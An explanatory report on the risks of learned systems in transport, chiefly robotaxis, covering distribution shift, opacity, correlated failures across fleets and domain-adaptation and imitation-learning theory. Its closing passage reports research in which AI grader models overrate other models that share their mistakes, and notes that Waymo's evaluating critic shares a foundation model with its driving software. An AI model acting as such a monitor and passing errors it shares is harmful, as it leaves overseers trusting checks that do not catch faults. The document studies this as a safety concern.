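# Risks of relying on machine-learned decisions in transport and infrastructure

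## What has been handed to learned systems, and which risks are new

A machine-learned system, or learned system, is software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing rule by rule. Transport companies, road authorities and grid operators now use these systems in work that drivers, dispatchers and control-room staff once did. They have replaced people most fully in robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In aircraft, on railways and in power grids, they mostly forecast or recommend, and a person or an older kind of program decides.

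Handing decisions to learned systems brings four risks. A system can fail in conditions unlike those in its training. Operators and investigators may be unable to find out why it made a decision. Many copies of it can fail together. These problems may also grow as these systems are deployed more widely. Human drivers and controllers have their own version of each risk, so what matters is how the machine's version differs.

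### A junction with its lights out

When a power cut puts out the traffic lights at a junction, California law requires drivers to treat it as a four-way stop, halting and then going in order of arrival. A human driver half remembers the rule, slows down, watches what everyone else is doing, makes eye contact with someone and edges out. If a police officer is directing traffic, the driver obeys the officer instead of the rule. Drivers learn most of this from a lifetime of dealing with other people, and very little from practice with dark signals.

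Developers train an automated vehicle's software on recordings of driving, using an optimisation procedure to set the numbers that determine how it behaves. These recordings contain few rare events, so developers add more in simulation. Waymo (2026), the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, claims that its driving software has covered billions of virtual miles. It now has a generative model that can start from a real event and simulate a continuation that never happened, producing the camera and lidar images (lidar measures distance with laser pulses).

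Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as an unlit traffic signal and a pickup truck coming from the left. Planning turns that description into a path and a speed. When engineers build the two as separate programs, they can inspect the description to see which one failed. Companies are moving away from this separation. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* traces the shift through EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps raw camera data directly to planned trajectories. Waymo did not consider EMMA ready for the road, but it has since revealed that a foundation model (one large network that serves many tasks) controls its commercial cars. Waymo says it trains this model end to end, adjusting the whole chain from sensors to driving at once, as Tesla does with its own system. EMMA could also list the objects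 it had detected, but because it produced the list alongside the plan, the list does not prove what the plan was based on.

How far to trust such a model alone is still disputed. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks, because even the largest models hallucinate and a moving car has no refresh button. Waymo's own cars also run a model with end-to-end training, so he presumably objects to relying on that model with nothing else to catch its errors.

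Whether a driverless car should be at a given junction depends on its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A human driving licence is much less restrictive. The operator sets the domain, but a regulator can change it. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, after three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 and another reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle that was holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo's domain had included freeways, but roadworks come and go within a domain, and a map made a year ahead will not show them.

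Even when a car is inside its operating domain, its software may produce a doubtful plan. Waymo's cars treat unlit traffic signals as four-way stops, but the software sometimes sends a human a request for confirmation first, as the company explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In this arrangement, called remote assistance, staff answer the vehicle's questions without steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares it to phoning a friend. The driving software stays in control, continues to process sensor data while it waits, and resolves the vast majority of such situations without help. It can also reject the answer, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from those abroad. The number of staff is a tighter limit than the delay. In February 2026 about 70 assistants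 were on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, which is plenty if questions arrive one at a time.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, does not accept the comparison of remote assistance to phoning a friend. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that Waymo's remote assistants are drivers in a real sense, even if they do not fully operate the car, which would raise questions about their qualifications. Practice also varies between companies. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Zoox works much as Waymo does, while Baidu's remote operators can drive the vehicle and Tesla's in Austin could intervene when a car got stuck, though the details are unclear.

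If the software finds no acceptable plan and receives no useful answer, the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles are generally programmed to stop when uncertain. Stopping is nearly always right for one car on a quiet street, but much less clearly so in the middle of a junction with an ambulance behind, or when many cars stop at once, as robotaxis have in San Francisco and Wuhan.

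### Where learned systems decide, advise or play no part

In a robotaxi, the learned system makes driving decisions hundreds of times a minute, and people have only a minor role. In a private car with driver assistance, the system may do as much of the steering and braking, but the person in the driver's seat must supervise it and is responsible.

Learned systems have a smaller role outside cars. Most traffic lights follow fixed timetables or formulas that engineers wrote, and learned tools mainly estimate traffic from cameras or suggest better timings to the people who set them. Airliner autopilots follow explicit control laws that regulators have certified. Learned models help predict arrival times or maintenance needs, but air traffic controllers still give the clearances. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s on conventional signalling logic rather than learned models, and railways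 use learned systems chiefly to inspect track and equipment. Grid operators use them to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, then schedule power stations with optimisation programs built on explicit equations. Protective relays cut off faulty lines at thresholds that engineers chose.

The distinction between advice and decision is less clear than this suggests. If a dispatcher has accepted a forecast every day for three years, and has ten minutes to act and no other forecast to compare it with, then in practice the forecast determines what the dispatcher does.

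### How many robotaxis there are

Companies count differently, so the source of each number matters. Waymo's own fleet figure dates from February. The newer figure, about 4,000, comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Semafor, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It is plausible because Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, reproduced by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, total at least 3,600 for the start of September. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* repeats TechCrunch's figures for markets and weekly rides. Hubbard (2026) reports the state regulator's California count in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

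Baidu, the Chinese search company that runs Apollo Go, gave figures for cities and kilometres but not for rides in its third-quarter results (Baidu, 2026), so the table uses the ride count from its January to March filing (Baidu, 2026). The count of Tesla's vehicles comes from a public register in Texas, which Tesla Mag consulted for *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026). Tesla's mileage is a company claim that Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The figures for Zoox, which Amazon owns, come from the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

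| Operator | Vehicles | Cities | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000, October 2026 (Stumpf, from unnamed sources) | 15 markets, late 2026 (UA.News) | Over 500,000 paid rides a week, 2026 (UA.News); 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard) |
| Apollo Go | Not given | 30, including test sites, October 2026 (Baidu) | 3.2 million driverless rides, January to March 2026 (Baidu) |
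| Tesla | 1,556 on the Texas register, 25 November 2026 (Tesla Mag) | 8, November 2026 (Tesla Mag) | Not given; 10 million autonomous miles by 2 December 2026 (Kothari) |
| Zoox | Not given | 2 open to the public, November 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | Over 1 million riders to date, November 2026 (Los Angeles Times) |

A car registered in Texas may not be in service. One day after the date in the table, Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seaters without a steering wheel, registered there, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Tesla's mileage is also uncertain, because the company did not make clear whether it includes supervised driving. Apollo Go's distance does include some supervised driving. Its cars had covered over 350 million kilometres by August, of which Baidu (2026) counted over 240 million as fully driverless.

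Robotaxi companies are still clearly moving toward larger fleets. *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (Insurance Journal, 2026) counted 59 Tesla robotaxis in June. Waymo is aiming for 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Semafor's sources. Zoox has a federal exemption to charge for rides in its own car, which has no steering wheel, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

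### The four risks and their human counterparts

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it is used in. It affects people too, and many drivers slide off the road on the first icy morning of winter. But a person usually notices that something is strange, slows down, and can draw on other experience to work out what it might be. A learned model produces an output for any input, even an unfamiliar one, and its measure of its own confidence may not drop when it should. Waymo's confirmation requests are one attempt to build in this ability to notice, but they help only when the software detects its own uncertainty.

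Opacity is the inability of operators, investigators or the public to find out why a system decided as it did. Human drivers also explain their decisions poorly. After a crash, they say that the other car came out of nowhere, and they may sincerely believe it. A robotaxi's logs show what happened better than any witness can, but they can be much less informative about why, because the reason is spread across a vast set of fitted numbers that nobody can question. Opacity also arises when a company knows what happened and does not disclose it, a problem that better methods for interpreting neural networks would not solve. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society urged Waymo to be far more forthcoming about its traffic jams, cars that had failed to stop for school buses, and a car that had failed to detect a stowaway in its trunk.

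Failures are correlated when several units fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. If two cars each fail at one in a thousand dark junctions, and their failures are independent, both will fail at the same junction one time in a million. If they run the same software and the same feature of the scene makes it fail, both could fail as often as one time in a thousand. People also err together, in fog or on New Year's Eve. Fog is a common cause, which means one defect, event or lost service that makes many units fail at once. But drivers respond to fog in different ways. Some brake early, some brake late, and some stay at home. The vehicles in a fleet, meaning all those that run one operator's software, vary less in how they respond.

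The same uniformity makes repair quick. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo could send every car more information about outages in an over-the-air update (a software change sent by network), whereas human drivers learn one by one. A bad update would spread just as easily. Shared parts can also affect testing. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) presents it as a strength that the company's driving software, its simulator and the "critic" that grades the driving all draw on one foundation model. That may be a strength, but it also means that a blind spot in the model could appear in both the driving software and the systems that test it.

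Growth increases risk first by increasing exposure, the miles, hours or decisions over which harm could occur. This is also true of human drivers, whose crashes rise roughly in proportion to their number. In a fleet, growth also lets a single common cause affect more vehicles at once, and it makes arrangements that suited a smaller operation inadequate. Waymo has admitted that it had to revise its confirmation requests, which it set up during early deployment and which coped with smaller outages, to match its present scale. A larger fleet also meets rare events more often. An event that occurs once in ten million miles would come up about once every nineteen years in a test fleet that drives 10,000 miles a week, but every two and a half weeks at the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February. Growth multiplies any benefit as well. According to Waymo's own data, which El Español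 relays in *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

### When the model is not what failed

If the car stops at the dark junction and stays there, a bystander can't tell why. The learned model may have failed, either because the perception system misread the unlit signal as red or because the planner never found an acceptable gap in traffic. But the model may also have produced a good plan that a hand-written rule required a human to confirm, and no one did because the mobile network was down or every assistant was busy.

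Waymo's own account of the San Francisco power cut suggests that the main problem lay outside the learned model. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. If so, the remedy would have been more staff or a less cautious rule, rather than more training on images of dark traffic lights, and a fleet with no learned parts could have failed in the same way. The model can't be ruled out as a contributing cause, though, because a system with well-founded confidence at dark junctions would have needed fewer confirmations.

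The system around a model can also hide its weaknesses. When a remote assistant helps a car through a confusing junction, the crash statistics reflect their combined performance, so outsiders cannot tell how the model would have done alone. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously; they respond to requests from the driving software. If a car is in somebody's way but its software detects no problem, it may not request help. Axios, in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), treated one such emergency as exposing the limits of remote supervision when the public needs a car dealt with urgently.

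### What different kinds of evidence are good for

Mathematics and simulation can show that a failure is possible and how it would scale under given assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold on a real street. Tests of learned models provide more direct evidence. A researcher can change one thing, such as adding fog or putting a sticker on a sign, and watch the output change, which is strong evidence of cause. However, outsiders seldom get to test the models that companies actually run. Experiments on human supervisors are also removed from real operation. They measure reaction times and missed warnings well, but usually with volunteers in a simulator who know that nobody will die.

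Crash statistics are the best available evidence on ordinary harm, provided that the comparison with human drivers is fair. They reveal little about events that have not happened yet, or about a thousand cars blocking a city without hitting anything. Incident reports do record events like that blockage. They prove that something can happen but not how often, because reporters cover the car that stalled and ignore the thousands that kept driving. Recall records, which document formal corrections of safety defects, are good evidence that every vehicle in a fleet had the same fault, but the manufacturer chooses how to describe it.

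Only investigations can show why a particular system did what it did, but they are slow and depend on access to the company's logs. Grids, railways and aviation have longer operating records and a stricter safety culture, but their experience is mostly with systems that only advise. Official assessments can draw on data that companies give to nobody else, but by the time the findings are published, the fleet assessed may have doubled in size and be running different software.

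## Theory: why a learned system can fail in unfamiliar conditions

Developers test a learned system on examples kept out of its training. If it gets 12 of 10,000 wrong, they can estimate its error rate at about 0.12%, just as a pollster estimates a state's vote from a random sample. Either estimate applies only to the population sampled. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) observes that most machine learning research assumes training and testing draw on the same distribution, or mix of situations. The usual guarantee for such estimates rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the inequality does not hold when the sample comes from one distribution and the true average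 from another.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a deliberately contrived example. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then given a photograph where that pixel is yellow. A rule that swaps the two animals whenever the pixel isn't red fits the training photographs exactly as well as the right rule, so we cannot tell from those photographs which one the network has learned. Nobody expects a real network to fail this way, but the standard theorems can't explain why it wouldn't. A driving model whose recordings show stopped school buses only in daylight raises the same problem, because "stop for the bus" and "stop for the bus in daylight" fit those recordings equally well.

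### How conditions can change

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual names for the kinds of distribution shift. In one kind, covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct response to each input stays the same. For example, in winter, snow hides lane markings and pedestrians wear bulky coats, but a self-driving car should still stop for the pedestrians.

Sometimes a system meets the same kinds of situations as in training, but in different proportions. Junctions with dark traffic signals are a tiny share of those a car meets on a normal day and a large share during a power cut, although such a junction looks and works the same in both cases. This change in the mix of groups is called subpopulation shift.

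In concept shift, the correct response to the same input changes. Most American cities let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign allows it. A self-driving car moved from Phoenix to Manhattan must therefore respond differently to the same red light.

More recordings of snow should help a system drive in snow, but more recordings from Phoenix will only strengthen a habit that is wrong in Manhattan. Which case applies depends partly on the engineers, because software that receives the city's name as an input can apply a separate rule in New York. It is also hard to tell from outside which kind of shift has occurred. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) points out that covariate shift cannot be verified statistically. Camera footage from a new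 city shows that the streets look different, but it can't show whether the correct actions also differ unless someone labels it with those actions.

### When unfamiliar scenes become common

A change in frequencies alone can do a lot of damage. Take a model that errs in 0.1% of familiar scenes and 20% of unfamiliar ones (invented figures, though laboratory tests have measured large losses of accuracy in real models). If a share *q* of scenes is unfamiliar, then

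average error = (1 − *q*) × 0.1% + *q* × 20%.

| Unfamiliar share of scenes | Average error | Part of all errors that come from unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 67% |
| 10% | 2.09% | 96% |

The model is identical in every row, yet its error rate rises about seventeenfold from top to bottom.

A test under the conditions in the top row would be unlikely to reveal a high error rate in unfamiliar scenes. Among 10,000 scenes, about ten would be unfamiliar, and they would contribute two of the twelve errors. If the model's error rate in unfamiliar scenes were 50% instead of 20%, the test would find about fifteen errors, a difference that chance could easily produce. Developers can avoid this problem by testing many unfamiliar scenes separately, provided they can think of them.

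### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David and colleagues asked how bad things can get when the distribution changes. They call the distribution behind the training data the source and the one the system meets in use the target. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, such as "stop" and "go", they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ.

Source error is the model's error rate in familiar conditions, which an ordinary test estimates.

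The distance measures how differently the source and target could affect models of the kind the developers are using. Take any two such models and count how often they disagree with each other on source scenes, and then on target scenes. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of models can produce, so half the distance is simply that gap. Developers need no correct answers to estimate it, only unlabelled footage from both places. (An estimate from limited footage adds a margin for sampling error, which grows with the complexity of the models.)

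The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single model can achieve. If Phoenix and Manhattan require opposite actions for the same input, no single model can do well in both, and λ is large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that making the two sets of footage look more alike doesn't help in that case.

The proof compares the developers' model with that best joint model. In the target, the developers' model has an error rate no higher than the joint model's error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. This disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most half the distance. In the source, the models disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source error rates. Combining these limits gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the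 joint model's source and target error rates.

The invented model above shows how loose this bound is. If 0.1% of scenes in the source and 10% in the target are unfamiliar, two models that agree on every familiar scene and disagree on every unfamiliar one will disagree 0.1% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. Half the distance is therefore 9.9 percentage points. If some model also handles every scene perfectly, λ is zero and the bound comes to about 10%, while the true error is 2.09%.

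The bound is less useful in real cases. The distance depends on the most extreme pair of models, even if neither resembles the one in the car, which is why *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) calls such bounds loose. Aaronson and colleagues say that in the example of the cats and dogs, the distance can reach its maximum although only one pixel has changed. A company cannot measure λ without correct answers from the target, which it lacks before it opens in a new city. For neural networks, finding the most extreme pair is computationally intractable, and an approximate search would underestimate the distance, which could make a safety guarantee too optimistic.

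Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 published bounds of this general type and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound. They then computed four of them on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under favourable assumptions. One was overlap, which means that anything the model encounters in the target could also have appeared in the source. All four bounds exceeded 100% error, so they were uninformative. Some became tight enough to be useful after the researchers set aside part of the training data to choose a starting point for the network, so the approach isn't hopeless. But the overlap assumption excludes wholly new scenes, which are what worries people about vehicles.

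A vehicle must meet a far stricter standard than a system that sorts digits. At 300 decisions a minute, a certified error rate of 1% would allow three wrong decisions every minute. A loose bound on the error rate can't certify that a vehicle is safe, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is dangerous either, since the true error rate may be far below the bound.

### Newer guarantees and their conditions

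Giving more weight in training to the recordings that most resemble the target, for instance by counting each snowy scene ten times before a launch in Minneapolis, can help or harm the result, and the available data may not reveal which. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that there are pairs of tasks that look identical in all the data available to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

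Recent work looks for conditions that real systems might meet. Aaronson and colleagues drop the requirement that source and target be similar overall. They prove that a learned rule that depends on only a few features of the input will carry over if source and target match on the features used by that rule and by the correct rule, however much they differ elsewhere. This resolves the red pixel example, provided the learner prefers rules with few features. Driving networks are opaque, so it is hard to list the features they use, which makes it hard to check whether the theorem applies.

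*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the older kind of bound. It uses a different training objective to remove the term for training error, leaving a distance specific to the chosen model, a small remainder, and λ. This advances the theory but would help a driving system little, because training error contributed only 0.12 percentage points of the 10% bound in the invented example, and λ, as Stavropoulos acknowledges, is unavoidable in the worst case.

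In one framework, a learner receives labelled training data from a source and unlabelled data from the target, then either produces a model with a guarantee or rejects the task, much as a company might decide whether its software is ready for a new city. Other versions let the model abstain on single inputs, more like a car that stops at one junction. However, the standard definition only requires the learner to accept when source and target are identical, so a learner could reject every noticeably different city and still satisfy it. When a learner does accept, the guarantee still includes λ, the lowest combined error that any single model in the class can achieve on source and target.

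### How small mistakes compound

What a car's cameras see next depends partly on what the car has just done. The discussion so far has assumed that the system's earlier actions don't affect the scenes it sees.

Failure in unfamiliar conditions matters most in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. For example, a driving model may drift slightly toward the kerb. Good drivers seldom drift, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from there. Because the position is slightly unfamiliar, the model's next action is more likely to be wrong, and the drift may grow.

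*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a model can perform than the expert it was trained to imitate. Suppose the model departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each of *T* steps incurs a loss of at most 1. The model's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. Roughly, the model has *T* chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε. That mistake may lead to states absent from its training, where it could incur the full loss at every remaining step, of which there are up to *T*.

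With ε at one in 100,000 and 100 steps, isolated mistakes would produce an average total loss of 0.001, while the upper limit when mistakes compound is 0.1. Doubling the number of steps doubles the loss from isolated mistakes but quadruples the limit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

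Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), supplies the missing examples. The learner drives, the expert marks the correct action for each situation the learner got into, and the developers add these examples to the data and train again. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The extra error then grows in proportion to *T*, as long as the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. The expert could quickly correct a drift toward the kerb, but not the mistake of pulling out in front of a tram. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the journey, the proof guarantees no improvement over plain imitation.

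Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game, where crashes do no real harm. Developers of real cars can let the model make its mistakes in simulation, which exposes it to the sort of states its mistakes lead to. How much this helps depends on whether simulated traffic reacts as real traffic would.

Theorists now think that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic growth in error that early work considered unavoidable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained linear growth without any feedback by changing the training objective to log loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to what the expert did. Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that a single model, used at every step, can match that expert.

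A year later, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for actions such as steering angles, which a model can approach but never match exactly. Even in a system that settles down after a disturbance, a smooth and predictable imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. The recordings it learns from may fit two different accounts of how the vehicle responds, and a correction that steadies the vehicle under one can destabilise it under the other.

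That is a worst case. Foster and colleagues found that the performance of a simulated walking robot with continuous actions did not fall as the task got longer. Simchowitz and colleagues found that expert recordings avoid the problem if they cover a wide enough range of situations. In their simulations, models that commit to several actions at a time also avoided it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that making fewer decisions leaves fewer chances for errors to compound. The drawback for a car is that it would carry out the later actions without checking its surroundings again.

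### Larger models and more varied data

The strongest counterargument is that developers have been shrinking the unfamiliar region for years. A model trained on many cities, seasons and simulated accidents will encounter fewer unfamiliar scenes, and may handle those better. In the invented example, cutting the unfamiliar share from 10% to 1% reduces average error from 2.09% to 0.30%. Cutting the error in unfamiliar scenes from 20% to 2% instead has about the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* accepts that broad training often improves performance in new conditions, but adds that no theory guarantees this for every possible target.

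Fleets also collect footage from the target environment by driving there. Ben-David and Urner give this practice some theoretical support in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. They show that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, but most of it can be unlabelled and therefore cheap.

How well training can prepare a system for unfamiliar conditions is an open question. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies when transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, can handle tasks outside the range they trained on, but its tasks were all linear relationships, which are far simpler than driving through a junction in the rain. No theorem shows how many conditions remain unfamiliar to a particular fleet, or how often it will make errors in them.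 Road mileage can help estimate both, but showing that a system is safe takes an enormous number of miles when dangerous events are rare. More data tends to remove the more common surprises first, and those that remain may be harmless or may be the most dangerous. If the correct action itself changes, as when a city rewrites its rules for a junction, a system cannot learn the new one from old recordings, however many it has.

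## Theory and simulation: how shared failures grow with the size of a fleet

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 cars, and each has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down in the road on any given day. On average, one car breaks down a day, and a single recovery crew can cope. Now suppose that all 1,000 cars break down together on one day in a thousand, and none on the other 999. The average is still one a day, but a single crew can't cope with 1,000 breakdowns at once.

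### The same average with a much worse worst day

The correlation between two cars' failures, *r*, measures how far they go together. At *r* = 0, one car's failure gives no information about another's. At *r* = 1, either both fail or neither does. If each of *N* cars fails with probability *p*, the average number of failures is *Np*, whatever the correlation. If every pair of cars has the same correlation, the variance, which measures the spread around that average, is

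variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

Each of the *N* cars contributes its own variance of *p*(1 − *p*), plus *rp*(1 − *p*) for each of the other *N* − 1 cars. The number of these pairings grows roughly with the square of the fleet size, so correlation matters more as the fleet gets larger.

For 1,000 cars with *p* = 0.001, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1 when *r* = 0, 3.3 when *r* = 0.01 and 32 when *r* = 1. Even with a correlation of 0.01, if one car fails, any other car has a 1.1% chance of failing that day, eleven times the usual 0.1%.

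If the fleet grows to 10,000 cars, the average rises to ten failures a day. If failures are independent, the standard deviation rises only from 1 to 3.2, so the daily number of failures becomes more predictable relative to the size of the fleet. With *r* = 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 3.3 to about 32, almost in proportion to the fleet, so the operator gains almost no predictability.

Even the standard deviation doesn't determine how bad the worst day is. The table compares four invented fleets of 1,000 cars. Each fleet averages one failure a day. In the second, the risk of failure varies from day to day, as it might with the weather, and follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for varying probabilities). In the third, cars fail independently except for a rare event that stops them all.

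| Fleet | Standard deviation | Days with no failures | Days with ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, *r* = 0 | 1.0 | 37% | One in about 25,000 years |
| Risk varies daily, *r* = 0.01 | 3.3 | 79% | About ten a year |
| Rare total stoppage, *r* = 0.01 | 3.3 | 37% | One in about 270 years, when all 1,000 stop |
| All or none, *r* = 1 | 32 | 99.9% | One in 1,000 days, when all 1,000 stop |

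The fleet with independent failures and the fleet with a rare total stoppage would probably have similar failure counts for decades. After ten uneventful years, an operator can't tell from these counts which kind of fleet it has. To find out, it has to look at what its cars share, such as software, maps, a mobile network and remote staff, and ask what would happen if each one failed.

### Why rival suppliers can fail together

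A city might license several robotaxi companies so that a fault in one company's software would stop only some of the cars. The benefit depends on how often the companies' software fails at the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of this problem at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their analysis covers programs that different people write to the same specification as a safeguard in work such as flight control.

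They start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. The difficulty of an input, as later work calls it, is the share of all the programs that programmers might write for the job that would fail on it. If two programs are picked at random, the chance that both fail on an input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

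If failures were independent, we would expect only the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Two programs can therefore tend to fail together even if their programmers never met and copied nothing from each other.

Suppose difficulty is 0.0001 in 99% of situations and 0.1 in the remaining 1%. The average difficulty is about 0.0011, so if two systems failed independently, the chance of both failing would be about 1.2 in a million. The actual chance is about 100 in a million, or 83 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the hard 1%.

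If each situation is one day in a city and a failure stops a company's whole fleet, each company would have a mass stoppage about every two and a half years. Two companies would stop on the same day about once in 2,300 years if their stoppages were independent, but in this model they do so once in 27 years. The hard days might be those with a widespread power cut or a freak ice storm, which are probably rare in every company's training data.

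Redundancy still helps, but much less than it would if programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee gave an example in which a single program fails 2 times in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cut failures about a hundredfold, but would have cut them more than 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, compared with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee made up the spread of difficulty across inputs because nobody had measured it. They also showed that on inputs where more than half of all possible programs would fail, adding programs makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong.

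Robotaxis from competing companies don't combine their decisions, so if one company's car misreads a junction, another company's car can't correct it. At best, a second supplier in a city can keep its own cars moving when the first supplier's cars fail.

### A test of independence with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more cases and compared its answers with those of a well-tested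 reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the joint failures, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities.

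Some of the students had made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of the two. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

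The experiment used a single problem, most of the programmers were students, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other software and did not make multiple versions useless. Transport engineers were already using pairs of programs. If the two programs disagreed, the Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnected after long enough, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red. Stopping when programs disagree protects against a fault in one program, but not against both giving the same wrong answer. It also requires a safe fallback, and a robotaxi that stops in the road whenever its two programs disagree might cause the blockage the city is trying to avoid.

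Testing can make failures more alike. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of acceptance tests so that a common set wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If a regulator made every robotaxi company pass one fixed set of scenarios, the companies would all fix the faults those scenarios expose, and their remaining faults would tend to appear in the same untested situations.

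### Do learned models share their mistakes?

The programs in that experiment were written by hand. Learned models might differ more, since training involves a good deal of chance, or less, if developers use similar data and methods. Researchers have studied this question as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off overall than noisier, independent judgements would.

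*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. This suggests that models from separate developers may be converging as they improve.

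In the same study, models that graded other models tended to overrate those less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. The critic that evaluates Waymo's driving software could make the same mistake, because the two share a foundation model, although the critic may have information that the driving software lacks.

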